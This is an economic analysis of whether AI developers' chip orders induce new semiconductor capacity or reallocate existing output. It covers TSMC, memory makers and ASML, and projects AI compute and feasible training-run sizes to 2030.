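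Cryptocurrency miners gave chipmakers little reason to build new capacity, even though they bought large numbers of specialised chips from TSMC in 2017 and 2018. In April 2018 TSMC lowered its growth forecast for the year, partly because demand from miners had become uncertain. It seems to have made most of their chips on lines it had built for phone processors and other products, and the customers for those products were still there when the miners left. Even a miner who paid in full in advance was committing to only a few months of purchases, which would end long before a new fab opened two years later.

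### Judging a new deal

A reader who wants to know whether a newly announced deal will lead to more chips can ask five questions:

1. **Does the buyer have to pay if it changes its mind?** Announcements often give the largest amount a customer might buy. The minimum it has to pay for is much more useful, as with Micron's $100 billion.

2. **When do deliveries start?** A contract signed in December 2026 can't induce much output before late 2027, or before the second half of 2028 if the chipmaker needs a new building.

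3. **How long does the contract last after the new capacity opens?** Five years from the start of construction is about enough for a fab in Taiwan, but not for one in the United States unless the buyer's payments start with the first delivery instead of the signature.

4. **Can the buyer pay in a bad year?** The years when a chipmaker most needs the guarantee are also the years when an AI developer is most likely to run short of money. Cash deposits help, but it matters where the cash came from. Hsiao (2026), in *South Korean chipmakers face financing dilemma behind AI memory demand*, describes industry talk of memory makers giving AI customers financial support to protect future orders. If a memory maker lends a customer the money for its deposit, the memory maker is still the one that loses when the customer fails.

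5. **Does the chipmaker have cleanroom space and machines?** If it has neither, the deal mainly decides who gets the existing output for the next two years. An order for EUV machines or an earlier opening date for a fab is better evidence of new capacity than the size of the contract, provided that it came after the deal.

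## If one buyer enters or leaves the market, how much does total chip output change?

A developer that buys chips in an ordinary market pushes the price up slightly, which leads suppliers to make more chips and other customers to buy fewer. The more strongly suppliers respond to price compared with other customers, the larger the share of the purchase that comes from extra production.

Economists measure these responses with elasticities. The supply elasticity, e_s, is the percentage by which output rises when the price rises by 1%. The demand elasticity, e_d, is the percentage change in what other buyers want, and it is negative because they want less. Suppose the market sells Q chips a year, a new buyer wants q more, and the price rises by a small fraction p. Suppliers then make e_s × p × Q extra chips, and other buyers give up |e_d| × p × Q. The price stops rising when these add up to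 the new order:

q = (e_s + |e_d|) × p × Q.

Dividing the extra output by the order gives the share of the purchase that is induced capacity:

e_s ÷ (e_s + |e_d|).

The rest of the change is chips reallocated between buyers. Animal Charity Evaluators' *Cumulative elasticity factor derivation* reaches the same ratio for a buyer who leaves, by treating the supply and demand curves as straight lines near the point where they cross. The result is exact only for a very small change in demand, and it assumes the price can move freely.

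These examples assume e_d = −0.5. If suppliers can't respond at all (e_s = 0), all the chips a new buyer gets come from other buyers. If e_s = 0.1, suppliers make about 17 additional chips for every 100 the new buyer gets, and other buyers give up the remaining 83. If e_s = 2, which might describe a market where manufacturers have had years to build capacity, 80 of the 100 are additional.

### What the published estimates offer

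None of the existing estimates of demand elasticity for memory and electronics measures quite the right thing. *The impact of market demand and innovation on market structure* (Siebert and Zulehner, 2009) estimated an elasticity of −3.03 for DRAM, using data that start with the chips of the 1970s. But it measured each generation of chip separately, so a buyer who switched from one generation to the next counted as lost demand. It also found that a 1% rise in the price of the closest substitutes raised demand for a chip by 1.85%. If all generations became 1% more expensive together, demand would therefore fall by only about 1.2%.

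ITIF's *Economic Consequences of Section 232 Tariffs on Semiconductor Imports* (2026) uses a price elasticity of demand of 1.3 (ignoring the minus sign) for computers, phones and similar goods, taken from a study by Cette and colleagues. If chips make up a third of the price of these goods, a 1% rise in chip prices would reduce sales of these goods by about 0.4%, which is close to the illustration.

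Consumers responded much less than that to the 2026 memory shortage. They bought about 10% less memory when prices rose to roughly 4.5 times their earlier level, which implies an elasticity of about −0.07. Their response will probably grow as the higher costs reach retail prices.

For AI companies, the evidence is even weaker. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) estimates how a model's price affects the number of tokens (the small pieces of text a model processes) that developers use per request. The estimates range from −0.12 to +0.19, depending on the statistical method. The effect of price is hard to isolate because people give their hardest work to the best models, so more capable models tend to have heavier use regardless of price. The estimates also exclude the number of requests people make, which could respond to price much more.

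The table shows how much these differences matter. Apart from the first column, it contains no measurements, since the supply elasticities are all illustrations.

| Other buyers' elasticity | New output if e_s = 0 | New output if e_s = 0.1 | New output if e_s = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.07 (consumers' memory, 2026) | 0% | 59% | 97% |
| −0.5 (illustration) | 0% | 17% | 80% |
| −1.2 (DRAM, all generations together) | 0% | 8% | 63% |
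| −3.03 (one generation of DRAM) | 0% | 3% | 40% |

In the first row, most of the purchase comes from new output even though suppliers hardly respond to price. Other buyers respond even less, so the price rises until suppliers produce most of the extra chips. If every fab is full, e_s is zero and all the chips must come from other buyers, even if those buyers hardly respond to price.

Supply elasticity depends mostly on how much time suppliers have. *Technology Rivalry and Resilience Under Trade Disruptions* (Miao, 2024) models the foundry industry as companies that first decide how much capacity to build and then compete for sales, which can't exceed that capacity. This fits TSMC well, because once its lines are full, a higher price leads to almost no extra output until it builds more capacity.

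A large order might also make later chips cheaper, because manufacturers get better with practice. Goldberg, Juhász and colleagues (2026), in *Industrial Policy in the Global Semiconductor Sector*, estimate this learning effect at around 22%, which conventionally means that costs fall by 22% each time total past output doubles. An order that raised a node's total past output by 1% would then cut costs by less than 0.4%, so the effect hardly matters for a single buyer.

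### When the seller rations

The formula fits memory better than processor wafers, because memory makers have let prices rise and TSMC mostly hasn't. TSMC charges less than many customers would pay, so a new order lengthens its queue instead of raising its price. The order therefore doesn't price out other customers or bring TSMC extra revenue per wafer that might encourage it to build more capacity.

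TSMC may then refuse a late order, which changes nothing, or accept it and give another customer fewer wafers. Chiam and colleagues expected this to last until about early 2028. Chen (2026) reports in *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* that TSMC was reallocating its 3-nanometre capacity in September as customers' orders changed. Amazon's chip-design arm, Annapurna, got more of this capacity because it had more AI chips ready for production.

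In December, C.C. Wei told customers at the ceremony for TSMC's fifth Arizona fab, "I don't have any more wafers to share with you." TechSpot's *TSMC's CEO jokes that chip shortage is the fault of ASML* (2026) reports that he then pointed out the heads of the toolmakers ASML and Lam Research in the audience and jokingly asked customers to remember their faces. TSMC has an interest in blaming its suppliers, but they do have long order backlogs. HardverFokusz.hu's *Elfogyott a TSMC szabad gyártási kapacitása* (2026) puts ASML's unfilled orders at €38.8 billion at the end of 2025, more than its sales for that year.

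Late machines make it harder for even an early order to raise total output. If TSMC buys more machines because of the order, but those machines would otherwise have gone to Samsung, TSMC's new capacity comes at the expense of Samsung's. For an order placed early enough to affect construction, a better formula is

induced share = a × (1 − m).

Here a is the capacity the chipmaker adds to its plans for each wafer ordered, and m is the share of the necessary machines that it takes from other fabs. If TSMC adds 80 wafers of capacity for every 100 ordered, and half the machines would have gone to other fabs that would have used them equally well, the induced share is 40%.

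Rationing at TSMC can still raise output elsewhere. A customer who can't get wafers or packaging there may try another supplier, as some were doing by July, according to Chen. If that supplier has idle lines, the customer's orders fill them and total output rises at once. There was probably more room for this in 2025 than there is at the end of 2026, when Samsung's advanced lines are full too.

For memory, the answer also depends on whether one counts HBM alone or all memory. If AI companies pay memory makers to switch wafers from ordinary DRAM to HBM, HBM output rises but the total number of bits produced falls, because each extra bit of HBM uses wafer capacity that could have made three or four bits of ordinary DRAM.

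### Orders that move a fab's date, and orders that tip the decision

An order may persuade a chipmaker to open a fab sooner without changing how many fabs it eventually builds. Suppose TSMC planned to open a fab for 30,000 wafers a month in 2030 and opens it in 2029 instead. The fab will have made 360,000 extra wafers by the time it would have reached full output on the original schedule, enough for about 6.5 gigawatts of Rubin chips. After that, yearly output is the same as it would be without the order. For example, customers persuaded TSMC to open its second Arizona fab some months sooner.

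Getting the extra chips a year sooner matters a lot to a developer in a hurry, but a forecaster who counts the whole fab as induced capacity will overestimate how much the buyer adds to chip output in the 2030s.

Fabs also come in large units. A fab making 50,000 wafers a month produces 600,000 a year, whereas a gigawatt of Rubin chips needs about 55,000. TSMC won't build a new fab for one such order alone. But if it builds one each time firm orders grow by another 600,000 wafers a year, an order for 55,000 has about a 9% chance of triggering a new fab, which would add about eleven times the capacity ordered. On average, the order still adds about 55,000 wafers a year. So seeing no change after one order doesn't show that such orders have no effect.

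A shortage can also lead to more building than the unfilled orders would justify. According to Wang, TSMC said in June that it was speeding up its expansion because AI demand had caused shortages everywhere. Customers who fear being left without chips sign longer contracts, and TSMC has to consider whether those it turns away will help Samsung or Intel catch up. One more unserved customer adds a little to all of these pressures. The effect is easy to exaggerate, though, since TSMC doesn't take customers' requests at face value and can't build faster than its machines arrive. If it builds too much, it will probably build less afterwards.

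### What happened when buyers left

If other customers are waiting, output should stay the same when a buyer leaves, at least for a while. In three recent cases, suppliers lost Chinese demand or expected to lose it.

China was a major buyer of HBM in 2024. Epoch AI estimates that Samsung shipped about 7 million stacks worth $1.4 billion there in December 2024. American export controls then closed off most of the Chinese market, and the four largest American designers' share of the world's HBM rose from 64% at the end of 2024 to 97% a year later.

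It would be easy to conclude that they got their memory because China lost it, but most of the increase came from elsewhere. The rise in their share would by itself have increased their supply by half. The market roughly doubled in the same period. Together these changes tripled the designers' supply, and growth in the market contributed more than the change in share. (These are shares of sales in dollars, so higher prices may account for some of the growth.)

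The timing suggests that the controls and new chip designs both raised the designers' share. The share jumped in the first quarter of 2025, just after the controls, as one would expect if they had forced out Chinese buyers. Some of the jump was probably due to the December shipments, if Chinese customers were stocking up before the controls and would have bought less in the new year anyway. The share then kept rising as NVIDIA and Google brought out chips that needed more memory. Those companies would have tried to buy more HBM even if China had stayed in the market, and would probably have outbid some Chinese customers.

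Samsung's December shipments averaged $200 a stack, so they were probably older or smaller stacks than those the newest AI chips use. If so, American designers couldn't just take over the Chinese orders, and Samsung had to switch the lines to other products first. Some output may have been lost for a time. But HBM sales doubled in the year one of the largest buyers left, so any loss was small compared with growth.

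NVIDIA's decision to move TSMC capacity from the H200 to Vera Rubin is a clearer case, because the same company lost the demand and reused the capacity. In December 2025 TechInsights considered whether NVIDIA could meet $40–50 billion of Chinese demand for the H200. The Standard's *Nvidia halts China bound H200 output shifts TSMC capacity to Vera Rubin* reports that NVIDIA had sold none there by March 2026, although it had licences for what it called "small amounts". All About Industries quotes an anonymous person familiar with the plans, who said NVIDIA had to move on, "especially when there is a supply shortage of the more advanced products". This explanation makes commercial sense, and because it gives the shortage as the reason for the switch, there is little doubt that other buyers' demand replaced China's.

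The evidence from ASML is mostly a forecast. In October 2025, the company warned that its sales in China would fall significantly in 2026, but that its total sales would not (Reuters, 2025). In April 2026, the US Congress had before it the MATCH Act, a bill that would restrict sales of chipmaking machines to China. ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, said that "some of that demand could be absorbed by other customers in the current market" (Nenni, 2026, *ASML lifts 2026 forecast as surging AI chip demand boosts new orders*, citing Reuters).

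Dassen's other figures give a rough idea of how much "some" might be. ASML expected sales of €36–40 billion for the year, with about 20% from China, and had roughly €6 billion of Chinese sales still to come after the first quarter. Dassen said new restrictions could push total sales towards the low end of the range, about €2 billion below the middle. If the restrictions had blocked all €6 billion and total sales had fallen by only €2 billion, other customers would have replaced the remaining €4 billion, or about two-thirds. The restrictions would probably have blocked less, so two-thirds is an upper estimate.

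Nobody has been able to check Dassen's claim, because the bill was still a proposal in August, according to TrendForce's *U.S. May Push Near-Total ASML China Ban on DUV Sales and Servicing* (2026). ASML's rising total sales don't confirm it either, because much of the growth comes from EUV machines, such as TSMC's, which China was already barred from buying. Other customers can take over only the older DUV machines, but they need those too. Now that ASML can't meet demand for 2027 or 2028, they would probably take more of China's places in the queue than Dassen suggested in April.

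### One gigawatt for 2027

Suppose a developer decides in December 2026 to buy a gigawatt of Rubin chips, about 350,000 of them, for delivery in 2027. The order requires 55,000 N3 wafers, about 2.6% of a year's output at the rate Sohail reported TSMC had reached in June. It also requires about 2.3% of the HBM that Chiam and colleagues expected the industry to use in 2026. Together, the HBM and the ordinary memory for the accompanying processors take up DRAM capacity that could have supplied about 84 million phones with 8 gigabytes each.

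Almost none of the developer's chips will come from new capacity built to meet its demand, because a fab started now won't open in time. The developer might get TSMC to produce a few more wafers on its existing lines, but TSMC is already doing that for its other customers.

Most of the chips the developer buys would probably have gone to other AI companies. AI is likely to use about 86% of N3 wafers in 2027, so if TSMC took the 55,000 wafers proportionally from all its customers, the world's AI compute would rise by only about 0.14 gigawatts. If the developer buys from NVIDIA and NVIDIA's wafer allocation stays the same, AI compute won't rise at all, because NVIDIA will just be selling the same chips to a different customer, perhaps at a higher price. A higher price encourages new capacity, but most of the extra money would go to NVIDIA, which doesn't own a fab.

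### One gigawatt for 2030

A developer that commits now to buying chips in 2030 has a much better chance of adding to output, since there is time to build a fab in Taiwan and bring it to full production, and time for ASML to make more EUV machines. By Dylan Patel's figures, making a gigawatt of chips a year takes three or four of these machines, and ASML was already looking for ways to make more than 110 a year from 2028. So m, the share of machines taken from other fabs, should be much lower for 2030 than for 2027.

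How much capacity the contract adds depends on what TSMC expected before it was signed. TSMC already expects AI companies to want many more chips in 2030 and is building capacity to meet that demand. If its plans include this developer's likely purchases, the contract makes those purchases more certain but adds less than a gigawatt of capacity. The same contract with a customer TSMC had not expected would add more.

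Reasonable guesses might be 0.5 to 1 for a and 0.1 to 0.5 for m, which give an induced share of 25% to 90%. A firm contract for a gigawatt every year for several years probably belongs in the upper half of that range. An order for a single gigawatt in 2030 belongs near the bottom of the range or below it, because a fab also needs customers in 2031 and 2032.

Even a contract signed now might not increase chip output by 2030 if the chipmaker uses it to support a US fab. TSMC's fifth Arizona fab, part of a $265 billion expansion according to GeekRadar, might only just be starting production by then, and TSMC began building it without this developer's order.

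### A developer that withdraws

If the developer instead cancels an order for a gigawatt of chips due in 2027, another customer will almost certainly take the capacity. The lower of the figures an analyst assumed on TSMC's July call put demand for N3 at 30% above supply. At that level, requests for about 630,000 wafers a year go unfilled, enough for about 11 gigawatts. Even if nine-tenths of those requests were duplicates, the remaining 63,000 wafers would be enough to replace the developer's order.

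This argument holds for one company's exit, but not for a joint exit by all of them. If one developer gives up one gigawatt, buyers waiting in the queue take it and total output doesn't change. But if several developers gave up ten gigawatts between them, there might not be enough waiting buyers to take it all, and TSMC would then have idle machines.

For 2030, a withdrawal has roughly the opposite effect of a commitment, except that a chipmaker won't demolish a half-built fab. It can leave out machines it hasn't ordered or delay a fab it hasn't started, but the later the developer withdraws, the less output falls. Suppliers might also take a well-known developer's exit as a sign that AI demand is weakening, in which case output could fall by more than the cancelled order.

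### Would others have bought the chips anyway?

People who say a purchase makes no difference, because others would buy the chips anyway, are in effect setting e_s to zero in the formula. The opposite claim, that every purchase funds the next fab, is true only if e_s is very large or other buyers don't give up anything.

The claim about funding looks right. A gigawatt of Rubin chips brings TSMC about $1.1 billion for N3 wafers, and TSMC spends around 35% of its revenue on new capacity, which in this case is about $385 million. That would pay for enough of a $20 billion fab to make 11,600 wafers a year. Over five years of full production, that capacity would make slightly more wafers than the original order used.

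But TSMC would have received the same $1.1 billion from another customer, since one more buyer doesn't increase its revenue when others are already queuing at a fixed price. TSMC also has more cash than it plans to invest in a year, so a purchase can influence its next fab only by changing how much it expects to sell later. A late order that replaces another customer's changes that expectation very little.

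The claim is more accurate for memory, where an extra buyer does raise the price and memory makers earn more on everything they sell at market prices. *Thoughts on the AI buildout* advises against "underrat[ing] the elasticity of supply", because AI companies can afford to pay suppliers far more than new factories cost. Memory makers have had a year of higher prices and are building quickly, which supports that advice. But they can't add much output before 2028, and they have reasons not to end the shortage quickly.

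The argument that other customers would buy the chips if one buyer left is almost entirely right for 2027, and it has the better evidence, since other customers did take over the capacity that NVIDIA had set aside for China. The argument is weaker for 2030. Customers are queuing today because suppliers built too little capacity several years ago, and suppliers are now deciding how much to build for 2030. If they build enough to clear the queue, no one will be waiting to replace a buyer who leaves, as memory makers found in 2023.

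## How much AI training compute can reallocation and new factories supply by 2030?

AI compute output grows as chipmakers produce a greater number of advanced wafers, use a larger share of them for AI, and get more compute from each AI wafer. The share used for AI has grown fastest of the three, and it is the only one with a fixed limit, since it cannot exceed 100%.

TSMC's figures allow a rough split. The Standard's *TSMC says global chip market to hit US15 trillion by 2030* reports that TSMC projected an 11-fold rise in demand for AI accelerator wafers from 2022 to 2026, or about 82% a year. TSMC's N3 and 5-nanometre capacity has been growing by about 25% a year, so AI's share of those wafers must have grown by about 46% a year. For the third factor, Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, uses a historical trend of 35% a year in computing power per unit of chip area. Together these give

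1.25 × 1.46 × 1.35 ≈ 2.5,

which matches the growth in AI chip sales that Epoch AI measured. The match is partly luck, since the figures cover different periods and one of them measures demand instead of output. Still, it suggests that reallocation supplied about 40% of the recent growth, better chips a third and additional wafers a quarter.

Compute per wafer can keep growing, but more slowly than compute per chip. Dean expected NVIDIA's Rubin to be about 2.4 times as powerful as its B200, with a factor of 1.7 coming from the newer node, 1.2 from a larger die and 1.1 from other changes. The larger die doesn't increase compute per wafer, because fewer dies fit on each wafer.

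Growth in the total computing power of the world's AI chips may already be slowing. Epoch AI's *Estimating the costs of AI chip production* reports growth of about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, but in November 2026 Epoch AI reported growth of only 2.6-fold in a year.

### A projection to 2030

The usual unit for adding up different AI chips is the H100 equivalent, the computing power of one NVIDIA H100. The Longterm Wiki reports that Epoch AI had counted more than 15 million H100 equivalents worldwide, probably around the end of 2025. If that total grew 2.6-fold in 2026, it would reach about 39 million by the end of the year, an increase of about 24 million.

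The projection starts from there and makes three assumptions:

| Assumption | Low case | High case |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly growth in advanced wafers | 15% | 25% |
| AI's share of them in 2030 | 45% | 75% |
| Yearly growth in compute per AI wafer | 20% | 35% |
| Resulting growth in AI compute output | 1.5 times a year | 2.1 times a year |

"Advanced" covers the 5-nanometre family and everything newer. The high figure for wafers is close to the growth in the number of EUV machines under ASML's plans. TSMC plans to expand N2 and A16 capacity much faster than that, but from a small base.

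AI's share was about 30% in 2026, by a rough estimate. Epoch AI put the supply of advanced wafers for 2025's chips at 3.2–3.5 million, and 25% growth would make that about 4.2 million. AI's 60% of N3 comes to about a million wafers, and the Blackwell chips that NVIDIA still makes on the 5-nanometre family might add a quarter of a million. (Epoch AI's 12% for 2025 covers fewer kinds of chip.)

In the high case, phones, computers and everything else would have about 13% fewer advanced wafers in 2030 than in 2026. In the low case, they would have over a third more.

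The next table shows the results in millions of H100 equivalents, assuming steady growth and no scrapped chips:

| Year | Output, low | In use at year's end, low | Output, high | In use at year's end, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 24 | 39 | 24 | 39 |
| 2027 | 37 | 76 | 51 | 90 |
| 2028 | 56 | 132 | 108 | 198 |
| 2029 | 85 | 217 | 229 | 427 |
| 2030 | 131 | 348 | 487 | 914 |

If AI's share stayed at 30%, output in 2030 would be 87 million in the low case and 195 million in the high case. If the number of wafers stayed the same while AI's share rose and chip designs improved, output would be 75 million in the low case and 199 million in the high case. Reallocation and new capacity therefore matter about equally over the four years, and better chips matter more than either. AI demand didn't cause all the new capacity, because TSMC was already adding about 8% a year before the AI boom.

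Reallocation will probably add the most compute in 2027, when AI's share of N3 may jump to 86%, and new fabs will probably add the most from 2028. Once AI's share stops rising, the other two factors limit output growth to a factor of about 1.4 a year in the low case and 1.7 in the high case. Extending the recent 2.5-fold growth to 2030 would give an output of about 940 million H100 equivalents that year, almost twice the high case.

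### Do memory and packaging keep pace?

AI's use of advanced wafers grows by 27% a year in the low case and 57% in the high case. Memory and packaging have to grow at least as fast.

Packaging capacity can probably keep up with the high case. The Standard reports that TSMC forecast growth of more than 80% a year in CoWoS capacity from 2022 to 2027, and growth could slow considerably after that and still be enough.

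The supply of memory is more doubtful. By Patel's figures for Rubin chips, the wafers would make about 54 gigawatts of chips in 2030 in the low case and about 126 in the high case. (The high case would use about 60% of the world's EUV machines, so it fits under Patel's ceiling of 200 gigawatts.) At 170,000 DRAM wafers per gigawatt, the chips would need about 9 million DRAM wafers in the low case and 21 million in the high case.

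The world was making about 27 million DRAM wafers a year in late 2025, based on an estimate that OpenAI's 900,000 wafers a month would be 40% of output. If output grows by 10% a year, which is a guess, it will reach about 43 million wafers in 2030. AI would then need about a fifth of them in the low case and half in the high case.

But AI chips keep needing more memory. Chiam and colleagues expected Rubin Ultra, the version after Rubin, to carry about four times as much HBM per chip, and HBM to take up even more wafer area per bit in 2027. If the DRAM needed for each processor wafer only doubled by 2030, the high case would use up the entire DRAM supply. If AI could then get at most 60% of that supply, output in 2030 would be about 300 million H100 equivalents instead of 487 million.

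The low case looks achievable with the memory that manufacturers are likely to build, but the high case needs either much faster construction of memory fabs or chips that use less memory. A range of 130 to 300 million is more believable than the full range.

### From chips to a training run

A training run uses only some of one developer's chips for a few months. Its size is

chips in use × developer's share × share given to the run × speed per chip × utilisation × time.

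An H100 can do about 10^15 operations a second on 16-bit numbers. Utilisation is the fraction of that speed the chip reaches in practice, and Dean assumes 40%.

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report*, estimate that a single company holds 10–40% of data-centre AI chips. The range probably comes from Epoch AI's 2024 study of scaling, which gave the same range for a single laboratory. The study's only example is Meta, which reportedly bought a quarter of the H100s shipped to major companies in 2023. This is weak evidence for a figure about all AI chips, because it covers one company's purchases of one chip in one year and compares them only with those of other large buyers.

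The range also fits chip owners better than AI developers. Dean estimated that Google owned about 21% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2024 but used only about 30% of its share, or 6% of the world total, to develop advanced AI. OpenAI and Anthropic, which rent most of their chips, used about 5% and 4% of the world total. Dean expected the largest two or three developers to reach 15–20% each by the end of 2027.

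In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic's bill for compute and infrastructure came to almost $10 billion, according to Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. That is a rate of nearly $40 billion a year, which would rent 2.1 to 4 gigawatts at the $10–19 million per megawatt per year that data-centre builders charge for five-year contracts. Dean forecasts that AI data centres will draw about 29 gigawatts worldwide in 2026, so Anthropic's share would be 7–14%.

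A developer's share of compute can grow for a while even when chip supply slows, but this is also reallocation and has a limit. Anthropic's spending on compute is growing an estimated fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, while the world's AI compute grows 2.6-fold (You). If prices stayed the same, Anthropic's share would rise by about half each year and could go from 10% to 40% in a little over three years. After that, there would be few other buyers left to take share from.

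The table applies the formula to a training run in 2030. It uses the chips in place at mid-year, because chips delivered in December would arrive too late for the run. The run durations fall within the two to nine months that Epoch AI assumed.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips in use, mid-2030 (H100 equivalents) | 280 million | 430 million | 670 million |
| Developer's share | 10% | 20% | 40% |
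| Share given to the run | 20% | 40% | 80% |
| Length of the run | 3 months | 6 months | 9 months |
| Operations | 2 × 10^28 | 2 × 10^29 | 2 × 10^30 |

The high result is about a hundred times the low one, but the number of chips accounts for a factor of only 2.4. The rest comes from how the industry divides chips among developers and how each developer uses its share. Data on one laboratory's internal allocation would therefore improve a forecast of the largest training run more than another year of data on TSMC's output.

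Training with 8-bit numbers would raise all three results. H100s process 8-bit numbers twice as fast as 16-bit numbers. Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI compute on the forum LessWrong, estimates that Rubin processes them 4.4 times as fast, in a reply to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026).

### Taking chips from customers

If a developer uses 20% of its compute for a training run and 30% to serve customers, moving half of the customer compute to the run makes the run 75% larger. The developer then loses sales, serves customers more slowly or sets stricter usage limits.

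Developers can also free some chips for training by serving customers more efficiently. Epoch AI found that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, nearly twice as fast as the raw computing power of AI chips. If demand from a developer's customers grows less than 4.6-fold in that time, the developer can serve them with a smaller share of its compute and use the rest for training. But demand has been growing so quickly that developers have probably used most of the gain to serve more customers.

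*Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, less than a third of it on serving customers. If Anthropic stopped serving customers and moved that compute to research and development, R&D would have at most about 50% more compute.

A larger source of compute for final training runs is the rest of research and development, which includes experiments and generating training data. Dean expected the leading company in 2027 to spend 35% of its compute on experiments, 20% on generating data and about 20% on training runs. If that company paused its experiments for a few months, it could nearly triple the compute for a training run, but it would learn less about how to train its next model.

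Epoch AI's 2024 study assumed that about 80% of a developer's compute would go to training, on the grounds that a developer should use about as much compute to run a model as to train it. If each training run is four times as large as the last, the developer uses four units of compute to train the next model for every unit it uses to run the current one, so training takes four-fifths of the total. If growth slowed so that each run were only twice as large, training's share would fall to two-thirds.

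Compute can also move from research to customers. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that companies slow AI development this way and publish audited figures. In its example, capabilities research falls from 66% of a company's compute to 20%, while customers get 51%. Reversing this shift would give the company 3.3 times as much compute for capabilities research. In the projection above, chip output takes one and a half to three years to grow that much.

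These moves happen once, and they help less with pretraining if the chips are scattered across many sites.

### How earlier forecasts treated TSMC

Epoch AI's 2024 study examined whether training compute could keep growing fourfold a year until 2030, and concluded that a run of 2 × 10^29 operations would probably be feasible. It found that electric power would be the first limit and chip manufacturing the second. Based on chip supply alone, it estimated that a run could reach 9 × 10^29 operations, assuming the run used 100 million H100 equivalents. The middle case above allocates about 34 million H100 equivalents to a run, mainly because it assumes that developers use 40% of their compute for training, instead of the study's 80%.

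The study treated packaging and HBM as the main constraints and expected the supply of both to grow by 30% to 100% a year. That was a good forecast. The study cited projections that TSMC's capacity for CoWoS, its advanced packaging, would be 33,000 to 35,000 wafers a month at the end of 2024. TSMC reached about 39,000, then increased capacity by roughly 70% in 2025.

Its assumptions about wafers have proved less accurate. The study assumed that about 20% of advanced wafers would go to data-centre AI chips and that total output of advanced wafers would grow 5% to 20% a year. AI's share has probably passed 20% already. The study mentioned that AI companies might come to dominate TSMC's newest nodes, as Apple did when it took about 90% of N3 in 2023, but left this out of its main projection. It also calculated that wafer capacity could grow 27% a year if TSMC raised its capital expenditure 50%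 a year. TSMC's capital expenditure rose 37% in 2025 and should rise about 50% in 2026, so this faster scenario now looks closer to what is happening, although TSMC gets less capacity for each dollar than it used to.

Both errors make the study's estimate of chip supply too low. Accounting for the N3 shortage might have raised the study's forecast of AI chip production, because the shortage results from AI companies taking so many wafers.

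Dean's April 2025 forecast supports AI 2027, a scenario in which AI companies automate their own research within a few years. In the forecast, the world's AI compute grows 2.25-fold a year, from 10 million H100 equivalents in early 2025 to 100 million at the end of 2027. A factor of 1.65 a year comes from producing more chips, which is limited by packaging and HBM, and a factor of 1.35 comes from better chips.

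Dean wrote that wafer production was "very unlikely" to limit AI chip production over the next three years. AI had used at most 3% of TSMC's N3 and 5-nanometre output in 2023, and some of those production lines had been running at only 70% of capacity. Dean estimated that even if AI's use doubled every year, it would take no more than about 40% of that output by 2027.

N3 still ran short in 2026. The arithmetic was close, since doubling twice from 3% gives 12% in 2025, which matches Epoch AI's later estimate. The mistake was to add the two nodes together when AI chip designers were all about to move to N3.

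Dean's forecast of the total has still been fairly accurate so far. Dean expected 18 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025 and 40 million at the end of 2026, while the estimates above are more than 15 million and about 39 million. Dean's figure of 100 million for the end of 2027 looks somewhat high, since the projection reaches that total in early 2028 in the high case and mid-2028 in the low case.

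Dean also expected wafer limits to slow annual growth in chip production after 2027, from 1.65-fold to about 1.25-fold. With chips improving by 35% a year, compute would grow 1.7-fold a year, the same rate as in the high case once AI's share has stopped rising.

*Slowdown After 2028* is slightly more pessimistic and argues that training compute will grow three to four times more slowly after 2027–2029. Starting from the fourfold yearly growth in Epoch AI's study, this means growth of roughly 1.4 to 1.6 times a year, close to the low case.

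In *Scaling Limits to AI Chip Production*, Negele, Heim and Ruschhaupt look at the supply of trained workers rather than wafers, and conclude that manufacturing is unlikely to allow more than 10^36 operations of cumulative compute by 2034. That limit is too high to matter here, because even if the high case kept doubling until 2034, all the world's AI chips running at full speed would perform less than a thousandth as many operations.

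### Most Claude models needed far less compute than outsiders thought

In December 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer and a co-founder, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that most Claude models released that year used fewer than 10^26 operations in training, and that outside estimates have typically been too high. Some of these models advanced the frontier of AI capabilities. backslashN reports that Sam McCandlish, another co-founder, clarified that the figure includes both pretraining and reinforcement learning.

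Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, took about 2 × 10^25 operations, so most of the new Claude models used less than five times as much. AI 2027 predicted models with a thousand times GPT-4's training compute by 2027.

The method in the previous table would have greatly overestimated the training compute of most Claude models. About 27 million H100 equivalents were in use in the middle of 2026. Under the table's low assumptions, a developer would have used 540,000 of them for one run and performed 1.7 × 10^27 operations, at least 17 times what most Claude models used. Anthropic's spending suggests that it had closer to 5% than 10% of the world's AI compute in the first half of 2026, but using 5% would only halve the estimate.

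Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that Kaplan attributes the low figures to rapid progress in algorithms. For example, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet predicted text almost equally well after pretraining, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capabilities index. The gains came from reinforcement learning. A developer that can improve its models this way has less need for an enormous pretraining run.

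Anthropic's figure may not apply to the whole industry. McCandlish said that Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors, although it doesn't have their data, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). The figure also covers only "most" Claude models, and Nesov thinks the largest, such as Mythos and Fable, may well have used more than 10^26. Nesov guesses that Anthropic's next pretraining run, due to start in January 2027, will use about 1.5 × 10^27, down from a guess of 6 × 10^27 before the disclosure. The new guess is close to the 1.7 × 10^27 that the low assumptions give for 2026, so the low column may be a fair guide to a developer's largest model, even though it is far too high for a typical one.

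Estimates based on chip supply are therefore better read as limits on training runs than as predictions of them. A developer could carry out a training run of roughly 2 × 10^29 FLOP in 2030, the figure in the middle column. Kaplan's figures don't make that run less feasible, but they do make it less likely that a developer will need it.

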